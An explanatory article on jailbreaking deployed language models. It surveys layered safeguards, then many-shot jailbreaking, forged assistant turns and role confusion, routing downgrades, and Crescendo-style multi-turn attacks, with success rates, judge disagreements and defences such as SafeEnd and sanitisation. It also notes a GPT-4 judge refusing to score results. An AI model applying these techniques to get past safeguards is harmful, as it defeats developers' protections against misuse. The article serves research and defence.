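# Jailbreaks through conversation context, and exploits of model routing and access control, in deployed language models

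## How a deployed language model is protected

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or part of a word at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell access to their models through chat applications and through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text to a model and receive replies. A model that can teach biochemistry or find bugs in software can also help someone poison people or break into computers, so developers build safeguards into the model and the systems around it. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards to obtain help that the developer meant the model to withhold.

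Anthropic and OpenAI both protect their models with several layers of safeguards. Anthropic names four kinds for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026: classifiers that screen text, access controls, safety training, and monitoring after the event. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar set for its model Astra. The reasoning, as given in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that several imperfect layers together make misuse very difficult. This works best if the layers fail independently, but they are less independent than they appear, because most of them act on information that an earlier part of the system passed along unchecked.

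### From the account to the router

Suppose a small company runs a homework site on a commercial model, and a pupil asks a question about chlorine. The site's software sends the question to the model's provider. Providers arrange the steps that follow in different orders, and not every provider has every step.

The request carries a credential linked to an account, which is the provider's record of a customer. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that the software attaches to each request. OpenAI treats a key as a bearer credential, meaning that whoever presents it counts as the customer. OpenAI also accepts access tokens that expire after a short time, so a stolen token soon stops working. The provider may not know that the pupil exists. Anthropic, for example, lets customers decide whether to pass on an identifier for each of their users.

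Access control rules determine who may use a model, which features they get and how much they may use. The strictness of other safeguards also depends on the account. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, while Anthropic gives some manually vetted users access to models without certain output filters.

Usage limits restrict how much customers can use a model. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes caps on requests and on tokens (the words and word fragments in which models process text) per minute and per day, plus a monthly ceiling that rises with spending. A customer who has paid $5 in total may use up to $100 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 may use up to $200,000. OpenAI says the limits are meant to prevent flooding, share access fairly and manage server load, so they are based on volume rather than content. They apply to an organisation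 or project rather than a person, so the homework site and all its pupils share one allowance, while somebody who manages to open forty accounts gets forty allowances.

Next, a safety classifier checks the question. This is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that flags requests or replies that look harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) puts the text to be screened at trillions of tokens, so the classifier has to need little compute. It also has to guess, because a single question about chlorine often doesn't show whether the pupil has swimming pools or the history of gas warfare in mind. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and developers accept many of these on purpose. Anthropic, for example, sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

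No amount of tuning would let a classifier distinguish professional security work from crime using the request alone. Whether breaking into a system is a crime or a paid service depends, as Anthropic puts it, on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user can claim both in a request, but the request can't prove them. The classifier would have to get this information from the user's account, so any mistakes the provider made when it opened the account would also affect the classifier's decisions.

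A router, which decides which of several models answers a request, may come after the classifier or contain it. Some routing is a safety measure, such as a fallback that sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with flagged biology questions to Fable 5. A fallback works only if the flag is right and the weaker model is harmless enough. Routing can also reduce safety. If the weaker model is worse at refusing, an attacker may prefer to be routed to it. Security engineers use the term "downgrade attack" for making a system use a weaker component than it otherwise would.

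### The model and its context

The provider's software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before writing its next reply. The context includes the application developer's instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A turn is one message, labeled "user" for the person or "assistant" for the model.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an API that is stateless by default, meaning that it keeps no record of the conversation and the customer's software sends the whole history each time. The same documentation tells customers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude and that they can write these themselves. OpenAI (2024), an early rulebook for the company's models, describes assistant messages as text sampled from the language model, but also notes that the application sets the labels from outside. On a stateless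 interface of this kind, the label "assistant" is therefore only the customer's claim that the model wrote the message. Anthropic has since added an option, still in beta, to keep the conversation on the provider's side for a short time.

A prefill is an interface feature that lets the customer write the opening words of the model's reply, for instance to set its format. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and its newer models return an error.

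The software joins labelled messages into one sequence that the model can process, with special markers at the message boundaries. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why these markers should be safe. Only the provider's software can insert them, and if a user types a marker's name, the system converts it into ordinary text. In principle, a very small network could identify the role of every message with certainty by finding the last genuine marker and reading the label after it.

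In practice, a model's internal representation of who wrote a text depends largely on how the text sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text under five different role labels, so the probes could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. The passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as "own reasoning" with correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's. One conversation is limited evidence, but user-like text labelled as a tool's gave similar results on several models.

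Edelman and colleagues agree with Ye and colleagues about the failure but differ slightly on its cause. Ye and colleagues lean towards style as the decisive cue, whereas Edelman and colleagues found that models use both style and the apparent structure of the conversation, and that the balance varies between models. Their explanation of why training doesn't fix this seems right. All the cues agree in ordinary conversations, so a model that relies on the wrong one makes no mistakes that training could correct. When they fine-tuned a model to resist forgeries of style, forgeries of structure still worked.

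Their proposed defence uses probes to compare the role the model has internally assigned to a passage with the role the provider knows to be true. It did very well in their tests. It would presumably be less effective against a customer who writes the assistant's turns through the API, because then the label and the style match and only the history is false.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, and the model writes it in this same stream. Anthropic lists declining among the skills that Claude learns in training. The same network writes both refusals and answers, and which one it writes depends on the whole context. No separate mechanism inside the model checks for permission before it replies. This is why developers report refusals as rates. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for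 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

An output classifier checks the reply while the model is generating it or just afterwards. It can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, provided that the danger is visible in the text and takes a form the classifier learned to recognise. OpenAI has also added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations instead of its words.

The last protection is the review of logged conversations. Some misuse looks harmless in a single exchange, so Anthropic summarizes interactions and checks the summaries for patterns across an account. It may then warn the customer or close the account. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the reason as studying and fixing jailbreaks. This review comes too late to stop the first harmful reply,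 and it can detect such patterns only while one person's traffic stays in one account.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Definitions of a jailbreak vary in scope. Microsoft's definition, which Kumari reports in *Explained*, covers any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail. In practice, the important difference between jailbreaks is breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Serious harm usually takes several steps, and Anthropic points out that a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

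There is some dispute about how rare universal jailbreaks are. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, but hopes to make universal ones very hard to produce. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Both positions could be true, since the other two models apparently resisted better.

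Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that the model answers. This rate depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a rate near zero shows only that the attacks tested mostly failed. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on a public set of 313 harmful requests. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded in 0 to 4% of cases (the figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's documentation). Their own attack, which exploits role confusion, succeeded in 17 to 52% of cases on the GPT-5 models and in more than 80% on the others.

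A person or model, called the judge, also has to decide what counts as "answered". Anthropic uses its own models to grade the replies in its safety tests, and humans also review them. A judge that checks only for refusals will count a compliant but useless reply as a success, while one that requires usable instructions will not. Two papers with different judges can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

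Jailbreaks are easily confused with indirect prompt injections, in which an AI agent (a model that can operate tools) obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in content such as a web page or an email. The user has done nothing wrong and is typically the victim. The instruction may even be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email. In one test, Edelman and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output and made them look like messages from the user. GPT-5.4 followed them 47.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the same instructions really came from the user. The test gave the attacker more freedom than many real systems would allow, but in it the model barely distinguished between its user and a stranger.

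To prevent this, developers train models to rank instructions by source; OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the request comes from the real user, and the problem is what they ask for. The two sometimes overlap. Ye and colleagues count a user who forges the assistant's earlier turns as prompt injection, because in both situations text appears to have authority that it does not have. The cases that follow all concern the user, or whoever holds the access key, and exclude instructions hidden in documents.

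The ten cases date from 2024 to late 2026 and involve weaknesses in context, refusal, routing or access. Context weaknesses arise because the model treats the supplied text as genuine, as in many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented exchanges. Refusal weaknesses depend on what the model learned in safety training and how thoroughly it learned it. Routing fails when a user can influence which model answers, or when the router misjudges the request. Access control fails when the wrong person holds a valid credential. In each case, somebody attacked, tested or redesigned one of the protections described above. The evidence ranges from peer-reviewed experiments to a vendor's claim.

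## Many-shot jailbreaking: hundreds of examples in one long prompt

A customer who can write the assistant's earlier turns can write several hundred of them. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. A model that would refuse this question if asked it alone becomes more likely to answer as the number of examples, or "shots", grows. Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* made the technique public on 2 April 2024, after confidential briefings to other developers.

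Researchers had already tried the same attack with a handful of examples, but prompts long enough to hold hundreds were new. At the start of 2023, a typical model could process about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could process a million or more.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested five models that are now several generations old: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. Some test questions asked for help with harm, such as weapons or disinformation. Others were yes/no items from personality tests, where the wrong answer suggests a trait like psychopathy. Still others were innocent questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. The researchers generated the examples with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless.

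The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate on requests for harmful help was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the bad behaviour on the personality questions. A classifier that detects refusals scored the replies, so the success rates may include useless ones. A separate part of the team used its own code to repeat the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the attack outperformed the other jailbreaks in that benchmark.

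### Learning from examples in the prompt

The usual explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without further training. For example, a shop can paste thirty customer emails into a prompt, each labeled as a complaint or an order, and the model will usually label the next email correctly. In a many-shot attack, the examples are harmful questions with answers, and the model continues that pattern too.

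Anil and colleagues found that, on six ordinary tests of logic, common sense and trivia, models improved with the number of examples along the same type of curve as the attack. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned faster from examples on many tasks, and shorter attacks worked on them. The similar curves are fairly weak evidence for this explanation on their own, because the researchers themselves derived the same shape from two distinct toy mechanisms. If the explanation is right, developers would have the difficult task of removing the harmful use of an ability while keeping the useful one.

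### The power law

Success rates are a blunt measure when an attack almost never works. No successes in 100 attempts looks the same whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They took the natural logarithm of this probability and reversed its sign, which gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A probability of 100% corresponds to an NLL of 0, 37% to about 1, and 5% to about 3, so a lower NLL means a stronger attack. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law:

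NLL(n) = C · n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt. C sets the height of the curve, since the NLL with a single example is C + K. The exponent a determines how fast the NLL falls as the attacker adds examples. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the part of the NLL above K. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt gets longer. When K is zero, the law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where C determines the intercept and a determines the slope.

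The formula shows why it matters which of these numbers safety training changes. Suppose an attack succeeds once the NLL has fallen to some level L, and take K as zero. The number of examples the attacker needs, N, satisfies C · N^(−a) = L, and therefore

N = (C / L)^(1/a)

If training multiplies C by some factor r, it multiplies N by r^(1/a). The attacker needs a longer prompt, but a prompt of some finite length still works. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with L = 1 (a one-word answer with a probability of 37%, say):

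| C | Examples needed if a = 0.5 | Examples needed if a = 0.25 | Examples needed if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 256 | no number is enough |
| 8 | 64 | 4,096 | no number is enough |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | no number is enough |

Raising the floor, K, would also stop the attack. With K included, the formula becomes N = (C / (L − K))^(1/a), which has no solution once K reaches L.

A higher C can be enough if the prompt then needed for a jailbreak exceeds the context window, the longest text that the model accepts. If the prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens held 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens. At that size, 4,096 examples would need about 1.1 million tokens and 65,536 would need nearly 18 million. Anil and colleagues concede that a higher C might suffice for models with a limited window, but they doubt that this protection will last, because attackers can combine many-shot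 prompts with other jailbreaks that lower C again. In the a = 0.25 column, halving C makes the necessary prompt sixteen times shorter.

### What training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while models went through safety training. They looked at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, and at reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Both mainly raised the intercept and didn't reduce the exponent. (One figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the main text has it rising, which is the only reading that fits a safer model.)

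They then trained models against the attack itself, fine-tuning on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples and testing on prompts with up to thirty. The intercept again rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, also with attacks of up to ten examples, had the same result, and K didn't shift noticeably in any of these experiments. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak". However, thirty examples is a short range for drawing conclusions about prompts of any length, and the researchers left open that a different kind of fine-tuning might do better.

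Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They treat the model as if it were estimating which of several tasks it faces. Each task starts with a probability, called its prior, and each example multiplies the odds in favour of the task it fits. For illustration, if the odds against the harmful behaviour start at 1,000 to 1 and each example halves them, ten examples bring the odds to about even. If safety training lengthens the starting odds to 1,000,000 to 1, the attacker needs only ten more examples. This is worse for a defender than the power law, in which a higher C multiplies the prompt length needed.

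The Bayesian law was somewhat better at prediction. Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 5% of the data from small models trained on artificial text, then predicted the rest. The average error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law, although the two were about equal when fitted to all the data. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but had not reduced how readily the model learned that behaviour from examples. In the small models, more fine-tuning could eventually suppress this learning too, but larger models needed more.

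### Warnings around the prompt

Anthropic had more success with changes to the prompt than with changes to the model. Its blog post describes methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model sees it, and reports that one of them cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. This method, called Cautionary Warning Defense, adds warnings about jailbreaks before and after the incoming prompt. In the paper, Anil and colleagues report this result for requests in the "deception" category, with a prompt of 205 examples, and a similar trend for shorter prompts.

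The 2% success rate is therefore a result for warning texts on one category of requests, and it doesn't show how well a classifier can recognise many-shot prompts. The researchers also left to future work how much the warnings worsen the model's responses in ordinary use. The effect could be considerable if every customer with a long document gets a model that has just been told to expect an attack. Another defence in the same test, which placed examples of refusals before the prompt, lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%.

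### Does the content of the examples matter?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmless examples can also make an effective attack, which would be unexpected if the attack depended on models learning a harmful pattern from the examples. They filled the contexts of several Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of different material and then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. GPT-4o graded the replies. In a comparison of judges, it had agreed with the correct label in over 96% of cases.

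The length of the context predicted success better than the number of examples in it. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, even meaningless text worked at least as well as harmful examples. Success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as the power law would suggest.

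In all these comparisons, the prompt also contained an instruction written to jailbreak the model, which limits what the results show. When the researchers used a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though less so near the maximum length. The dummy text therefore seems to have weakened the models' resistance to the jailbreak instruction rather than jailbreaking them by itself. The basic attack in Anil and colleagues' study, by contrast, relied on the examples alone.

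In-context learning could also explain the effect of the harmless question-and-answer pairs, because they depict an assistant that answers every question, and a model could learn to always answer from them. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar. The effect of dummy prose is harder to explain this way because the prose contains no questions or answers, so length must have had an effect of its own there.

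Length can't be the whole explanation either. In one of Anil and colleagues' tests, the attack failed when Claude 2.0 received requests about deception after examples that were all about discrimination. It worked when the examples came from a wide range of other categories, even though none of them were about deception.

Perhaps the best clue is Kim and colleagues' own test of Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, harmful examples were effective and harmless ones were not, as in-context learning predicts. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. In-context learning may therefore drive the original attack, and training may partly suppress it, leaving a general weakness of refusals in long contexts. This is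 a guess from one small model, but it would reconcile the two studies.

It would also affect the choice of defence. A filter that looks for harmful examples would find none in dummy text. But the attacker's real question still appears in plain words, so a separate safety classifier may recognise it even when the model no longer refuses.

### Refusals in long contexts

Later work confirms that long contexts affect how often models refuse, but not always in the same direction. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that the position of a harmful goal within a long prompt can determine whether a jailbreak succeeds, and that interfaces for long documents would be safer if they placed the user's query at the end. In the study's initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the request appeared within a long series of earlier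 steps. Agents that work for hours build up a similar history even when no attacker is involved.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports tests of agents with padded contexts. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and for some models they rose significantly. The study questions whether a higher refusal rate indicates greater safety, because the rate doesn't show what triggered the refusals. Long contexts also made agents worse at their tasks. Grok 4 Fast, for example, nominally handles 2 million tokens, but its performance was already clearly worse at 100,000. The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that refuses after starting work may already have gathered information or called outside services.

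### Later defences

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, challenge the finding that fine-tuning does not change the exponent. (Panickssery was also an author of the original study.) They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the provider removes role labels such as "user" and "assistant" from the text a user submits. Attackers can respond by making up imitation labels, so the researchers included such attacks in the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included attacks that end in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and a few harmless pattern-learning tasks.

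On three of four test sets the slope disappeared, so additional examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. When the attack used 48 examples to try to make the model insult the user, the two judges rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests. This suggests that a developer can suppress the harmful use of in-context learning without losing the useful one.

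On the fourth set, the attack still grew more effective as examples were added. The researchers estimate that it would begin to work there at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the 8,192-token window they assumed, but Llama 3.1 models support up to 128,000 tokens. If the estimate is right, sanitisation again only postpones the attack, which would work well within the length the model can read. The researchers also suspect that some of the benefit of sanitisation came from the model's weakness, since an 8-billion-parameter model may fail to understand unfamiliar labels. Sanitisation also can't help where the API is designed to let customers write the assistant's turns, which is the weakness behind the Context Compliance Attack.

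*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to changing the prompt. Its defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request and its refusal after the user's question. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2%. The rate was 58.0% when the example was at the start of the context and 42.5% when it was in the middle, which fits the earlier result that refusals placed before the prompt barely helped. False positives rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test of harmless requests.

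Chen and colleagues' theory is less convincing than their numbers. They argue that harmful examples act like a temporary fine-tuning of the model, and they show that its internal representation of a harmful question drifts towards that of harmless questions as examples accumulate. But their derivation assumes from the start that the examples act as a small update to the weights, which is what it is supposed to establish. The update is also an average over the examples, so in this form it doesn't explain why more examples make a stronger attack. And in models of this type, text affects only the processing of later text. An example placed after the question can therefore affect the reply, but it can't move the question's representation back, as the theory requires.

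The numbers also need some caution. The main results are labelled as using 32 examples, but elsewhere in the paper Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen reaches its headline figure of 39.5% only at the top of a range from 32 to 256. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to exactly 0% on every model in the main comparison, an unusually clean result that deserves independent replication.

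In the paper's tests of commercial models without the defence, many-shot attacks succeeded in about 10% of cases on both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 12.1% with 256 examples. These rates are far below Llama's 63.5%, and some of the difference may come from filters around the models. Kim and colleagues excluded most commercial models from their study because built-in filters prevented a direct analysis. The rates for Flash and DeepSeek still rose with the number of examples. All four models are older than those released in 2026.

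## Crescendo: harmful requests spread over several turns

Crescendo, an attack that three Microsoft researchers published in April 2024, uses a real conversation with the model, whereas many-shot jailbreaking uses one that the attacker has made up. The attacker starts with a harmless question about a subject related to their goal. Each later message picks up something the model has just written and asks for slightly more. No single message has to contain the harmful request, but the model may end up writing something it would have refused to write if asked directly.

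Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, attribute Crescendo's success to the tendency of language models to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The model's earlier replies become part of its context, so after three increasingly detailed answers on a subject, a refusal would break the pattern. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, which describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain why it occurs. In that technique, people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

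Defences against forged messages can't help here, because every message is correctly labelled and the model did write the assistant's turns. A filter that checks only the latest message may miss the attack, since that message may only ask the model to expand on its previous answer.

### The 2024 experiments

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand. They tried ten tasks on each of seven models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B), with at most four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and resent it, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

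They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of these, a filter in the Gemini app reacted to the finished reply, and the researchers confirmed the success through an interface without that filter. The tasks ranged widely in severity, from instructions for making drugs or weapons to a rant full of swear words or a story with a knife fight. The result is therefore much better evidence of how widely the technique worked than of how dangerous the replies were.

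The researchers then automated the attack. One language model wrote the attacker's messages, and GPT-4 judged the replies. GPT-4 sometimes wrote that the task was complete but refused to declare a success, citing its safety rules, so the researchers added a second round in which GPT-4 reviewed its own verdicts. They report success rates 29 to 61% higher than those of other techniques on GPT-4, and 49 to 71% higher on Gemini Pro, using part of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The other techniques included many-shot jailbreaking.

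### Five attacks under the same conditions

Other researchers soon published their own multi-turn attacks, but the success rates were hard to compare because each attack had its own turn limit, retry rules and judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five attacks in a common framework, *MT-JailBench*, and ran them on the same 159 harmful requests. The five were Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating AI agents to plan and revise its messages.

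The researchers first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 interactions with the target model. They then limited all five to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also compared the verdict of each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-4o, in per cent:

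| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Crescendo, the oldest and one of the simplest of the five, moved from fourth place to first. Changing the judge alone cut Foot-in-the-Door's success rate by four fifths, and the smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's remaining success by more than half. Crescendo did slightly better with fewer interactions, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points don't mean much. Under the strictest conditions, X-Teaming had a success rate of 25.2% on GPT-5, Crescendo 18.3%, and the other three between 7.6% and 11.3%.

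The judge matters so much because many replies are neither clear refusals nor clear successes. For example, a model may decline the final request after it has already given useful information. The two attacks whose success rates fell most had used permissive yes/no judges. But when the judges must be unanimous, one mistaken judge can turn a real success into a failure, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the stricter columns.

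No automated judge seems reliable on every model. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared automated verdicts with human ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, matched the human verdicts on 92.6% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B, while a judge based on a GPT model matched them on only 13.4% of the replies from a small DeepSeek model.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from other attacks. The component that writes the attacker's messages accounted for most of the variation in success. The rules for rephrasing a refused message and for deciding when to retry had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming base each message on the model's latest reply, whereas the other three attacks use messages planned in advance. The researchers suggest that this may explain why those two did best. An attack that combined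 parts of both beat each of them on 19 of 21 models, which supports the component analysis.

### Many turns or many attempts?

A sceptic could object that many turns are largely many attempts. Each message gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and an attacker who can withdraw refused messages gets even more chances. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may succeed the tenth time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

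1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With ten attempts, it is about 18%. A model that refuses 98 times out of 100 could therefore appear highly vulnerable in a test with 50 attempts, even if the conversation did nothing to make it comply.

In some published comparisons, extra attempts alone could explain why multi-turn attacks succeed more often. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the model. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time.

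A similar doubt applies to *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), which tested circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations. In earlier work, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 3.8% of the time on average, but automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. Each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and withdraw ten messages. If an attacker made twenty independent attempts, each with a 3.8% chance of success, at least one would also succeed about 54% of the time. This match is a coincidence, because turns in a conversation are not independent and the two rates come from different tests. Even so, the gap alone can't show whether the defence is weak against multi-turn conversation or against repeated attempts.

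*MultiBreak* can be used to check the assumption that attempts are independent. It contains 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six messages from the attacker. The scripts don't change in response to the model, so one attempt is one run of a whole script. Song and colleagues counted how many scripts succeeded at least once in one, five and ten attempts, and did the same for older collections. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard as the judge, the pairing in which Llama Guard agreed best with people. The "if independent" columns apply the formula above to the rate for one attempt.

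| Collection | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 5, if independent | 10 attempts | 10, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 68.2% | 91.3% | 99.7% | 93.8% | over 99.9% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 48.8% | 71.9% | 96.5% | 77.5% | 99.9% |
| RedQueen (written from templates) | 7.0% | 21.2% | 30.4% | 33.6% | 51.6% |

Retrying helped in every case. It helped RedQueen, the weakest collection, most, with ten attempts raising its success rate almost fivefold. But the measured rates are all below the formula's predictions, as one would expect if some scripts nearly always work and others almost never do. So the objection is right that researchers should report the number of attempts, but the formula overestimates how much retrying helps.

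Retrying during the test also can't explain why 68.2% of the *MultiBreak* scripts worked on the first attempt. Some of the searching happened earlier, because Song and colleagues generated scripts over several rounds and kept those that succeeded on a panel of models. They used only open models to generate the scripts, yet 74.8% of the scripts also worked on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, as judged by Llama Guard. An attacker with a good script may therefore not need retries or feedback from the target.

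Song and colleagues found that six-turn scripts had success rates up to 44.8% higher than single-turn attacks in the categories where single-turn attacks were weakest. However, a different generator wrote the single-turn prompts, so the difference may partly reflect the quality of the writing. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison. It found that the same content could produce different outcomes when sent in one message or in several, and that protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. Splitting a request can therefore change the outcome, but it doesn't always help the attacker.

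### How much of the conversation is necessary?

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson tested the objection in another way. They took successful attacks, deleted the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the same score as the full attack, within a small tolerance.

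On average, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming needed only 51% of their messages, or between two and three, to work. Among two-turn attacks, the average was 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail, an attack that uses a specially trained model. A two-turn attack can only need 50% or 100% of its messages, so 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's worked with the last message alone. In those cases, the conversation had served to find a single-turn jailbreak.

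This supports part of the objection, but retries also affect this measurement. The researchers tried every possible length, and each trial gave the model another chance to fail. A lucky success with a very short sequence therefore makes the necessary conversation look shorter than it is. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated trials would give more reliable estimates, and that the deleted messages may have been needed to find the later ones.

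The next experiment included more recent models. X-Teaming succeeded within five turns in 13.8% of cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, as judged by GPT-4o. Continuing the failed attacks for up to five more turns raised the rates to 22.0% and 54.7%. Restarting them instead from their most promising point, with only the messages still needed to reach it, raised the rates to 33.9% and 63.5%.

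A longer conversation can therefore hinder the attacker, which doesn't fit the idea that a model's resistance steadily weakens as context accumulates. But some of the shorter history's advantage may again come from extra attempts, because finding it requires more queries to the model.

These results suggest that a long attack is mostly a search for a few messages that work. Reading the model's replies helps the attacker find these messages, but they often work again even when the replies are worded differently. A defender can try to recognise the harmful sequence or make the search harder. Some developers now measure their safeguards by how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak.

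### Scoring the whole dialogue

Existing filters offer limited protection against these attacks. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defences on GPT-4o against the same five attacks as *MT-JailBench*, with which it shares several authors. On average, the attacks succeeded in 58.3% of cases without a defence and 40.4% with the best guard model, a published Qwen safety classifier that checks requests and replies one turn at a time.

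Two defences that track risk across turns did worse than the Qwen classifier, leaving average attack success rates of 50.2% and 54.2%. Reading the earlier conversation was not enough by itself, and how a defence uses it evidently matters too.

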